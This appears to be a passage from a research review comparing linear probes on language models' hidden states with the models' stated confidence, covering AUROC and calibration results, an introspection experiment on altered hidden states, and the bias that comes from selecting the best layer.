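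A probe can beat a model's stated confidence on answers the model writes itself, even if the probe's layer is chosen before testing. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe on trivia questions and chose the layer using validation questions from the same set. They tested it on four question sets with two reasoning models. The probe beat the stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of ranking and calibration. For Qwen3-14B on Natural Questions, for example, the AUROC was 0.826 for the probe and 0.705 for the stated confidence.

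But the probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for one model and 0.637 for the other. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. The model's states predict the chance of success on a question better than its stated confidence does, but they are much less informative about whether a particular answer is wrong.

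Comparisons of calibration favour the probe further, because training on labels teaches it how often answers are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of being right and the actual share of right answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), this error was 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for a forecasting model's stated probabilities. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also uses labelled examples to adjust the output-based measures, which then generally have a lower calibration error than the probes. Such an adjustment doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't explain a difference in AUROC.

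The gap can also depend on how the researcher tests the model. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's hidden states during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6 percent of the time when they altered layer 0, but only 37.7 percent when they altered layer 6. Testing only layer 6 would therefore underestimate what the model can report. Before the network had any training, a probe located the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time, against 11.1 percent for guessing, so the probe could recover information that the network had never learned to use.

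### Claims that one model or method encodes more than another

A comparison of two models inherits the difference between their biases:

reported difference = true difference + difference in optimism − difference in missed signal.

Acharya and colleagues searched the same number of layers in every model, but choosing the best layer can still inflate some models' scores more than others, because weaker signals give noisier scores. This can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose all 32 layers of one model have a true AUROC of 0.95 and all 32 layers of another have a true AUROC of 0.75. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the reported difference averages 0.16 instead of 0.20 if the layers' estimation errors are independent, and 0.19 if those errors have a correlation of 0.9.

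More test data removes this distortion, but it doesn't remove differences between models in how much signal the probe misses. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Qwen2.5-3B scores highest with the last-token readout, and Llama-3.1-8B scores highest with the mean readout. These differences are no larger than the likely sampling error, so the table doesn't support any ranking of the models.

Villuri and colleagues' comparison across model sizes has a related problem. The probe's AUROC rises from 0.964 for the smallest model to 0.989 for the two larger ones, but the probe reads the answer token in the smallest model and the last input token in the others, so some of the rise could come from the change of token. Testing every model at both positions would show how much, although a model could still encode the information in a form that neither probe can read.

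Researchers who compare two readouts on the same model want to measure the difference in how much signal each one misses, so they need to remove only the optimistic bias that comes from reporting the best layer.
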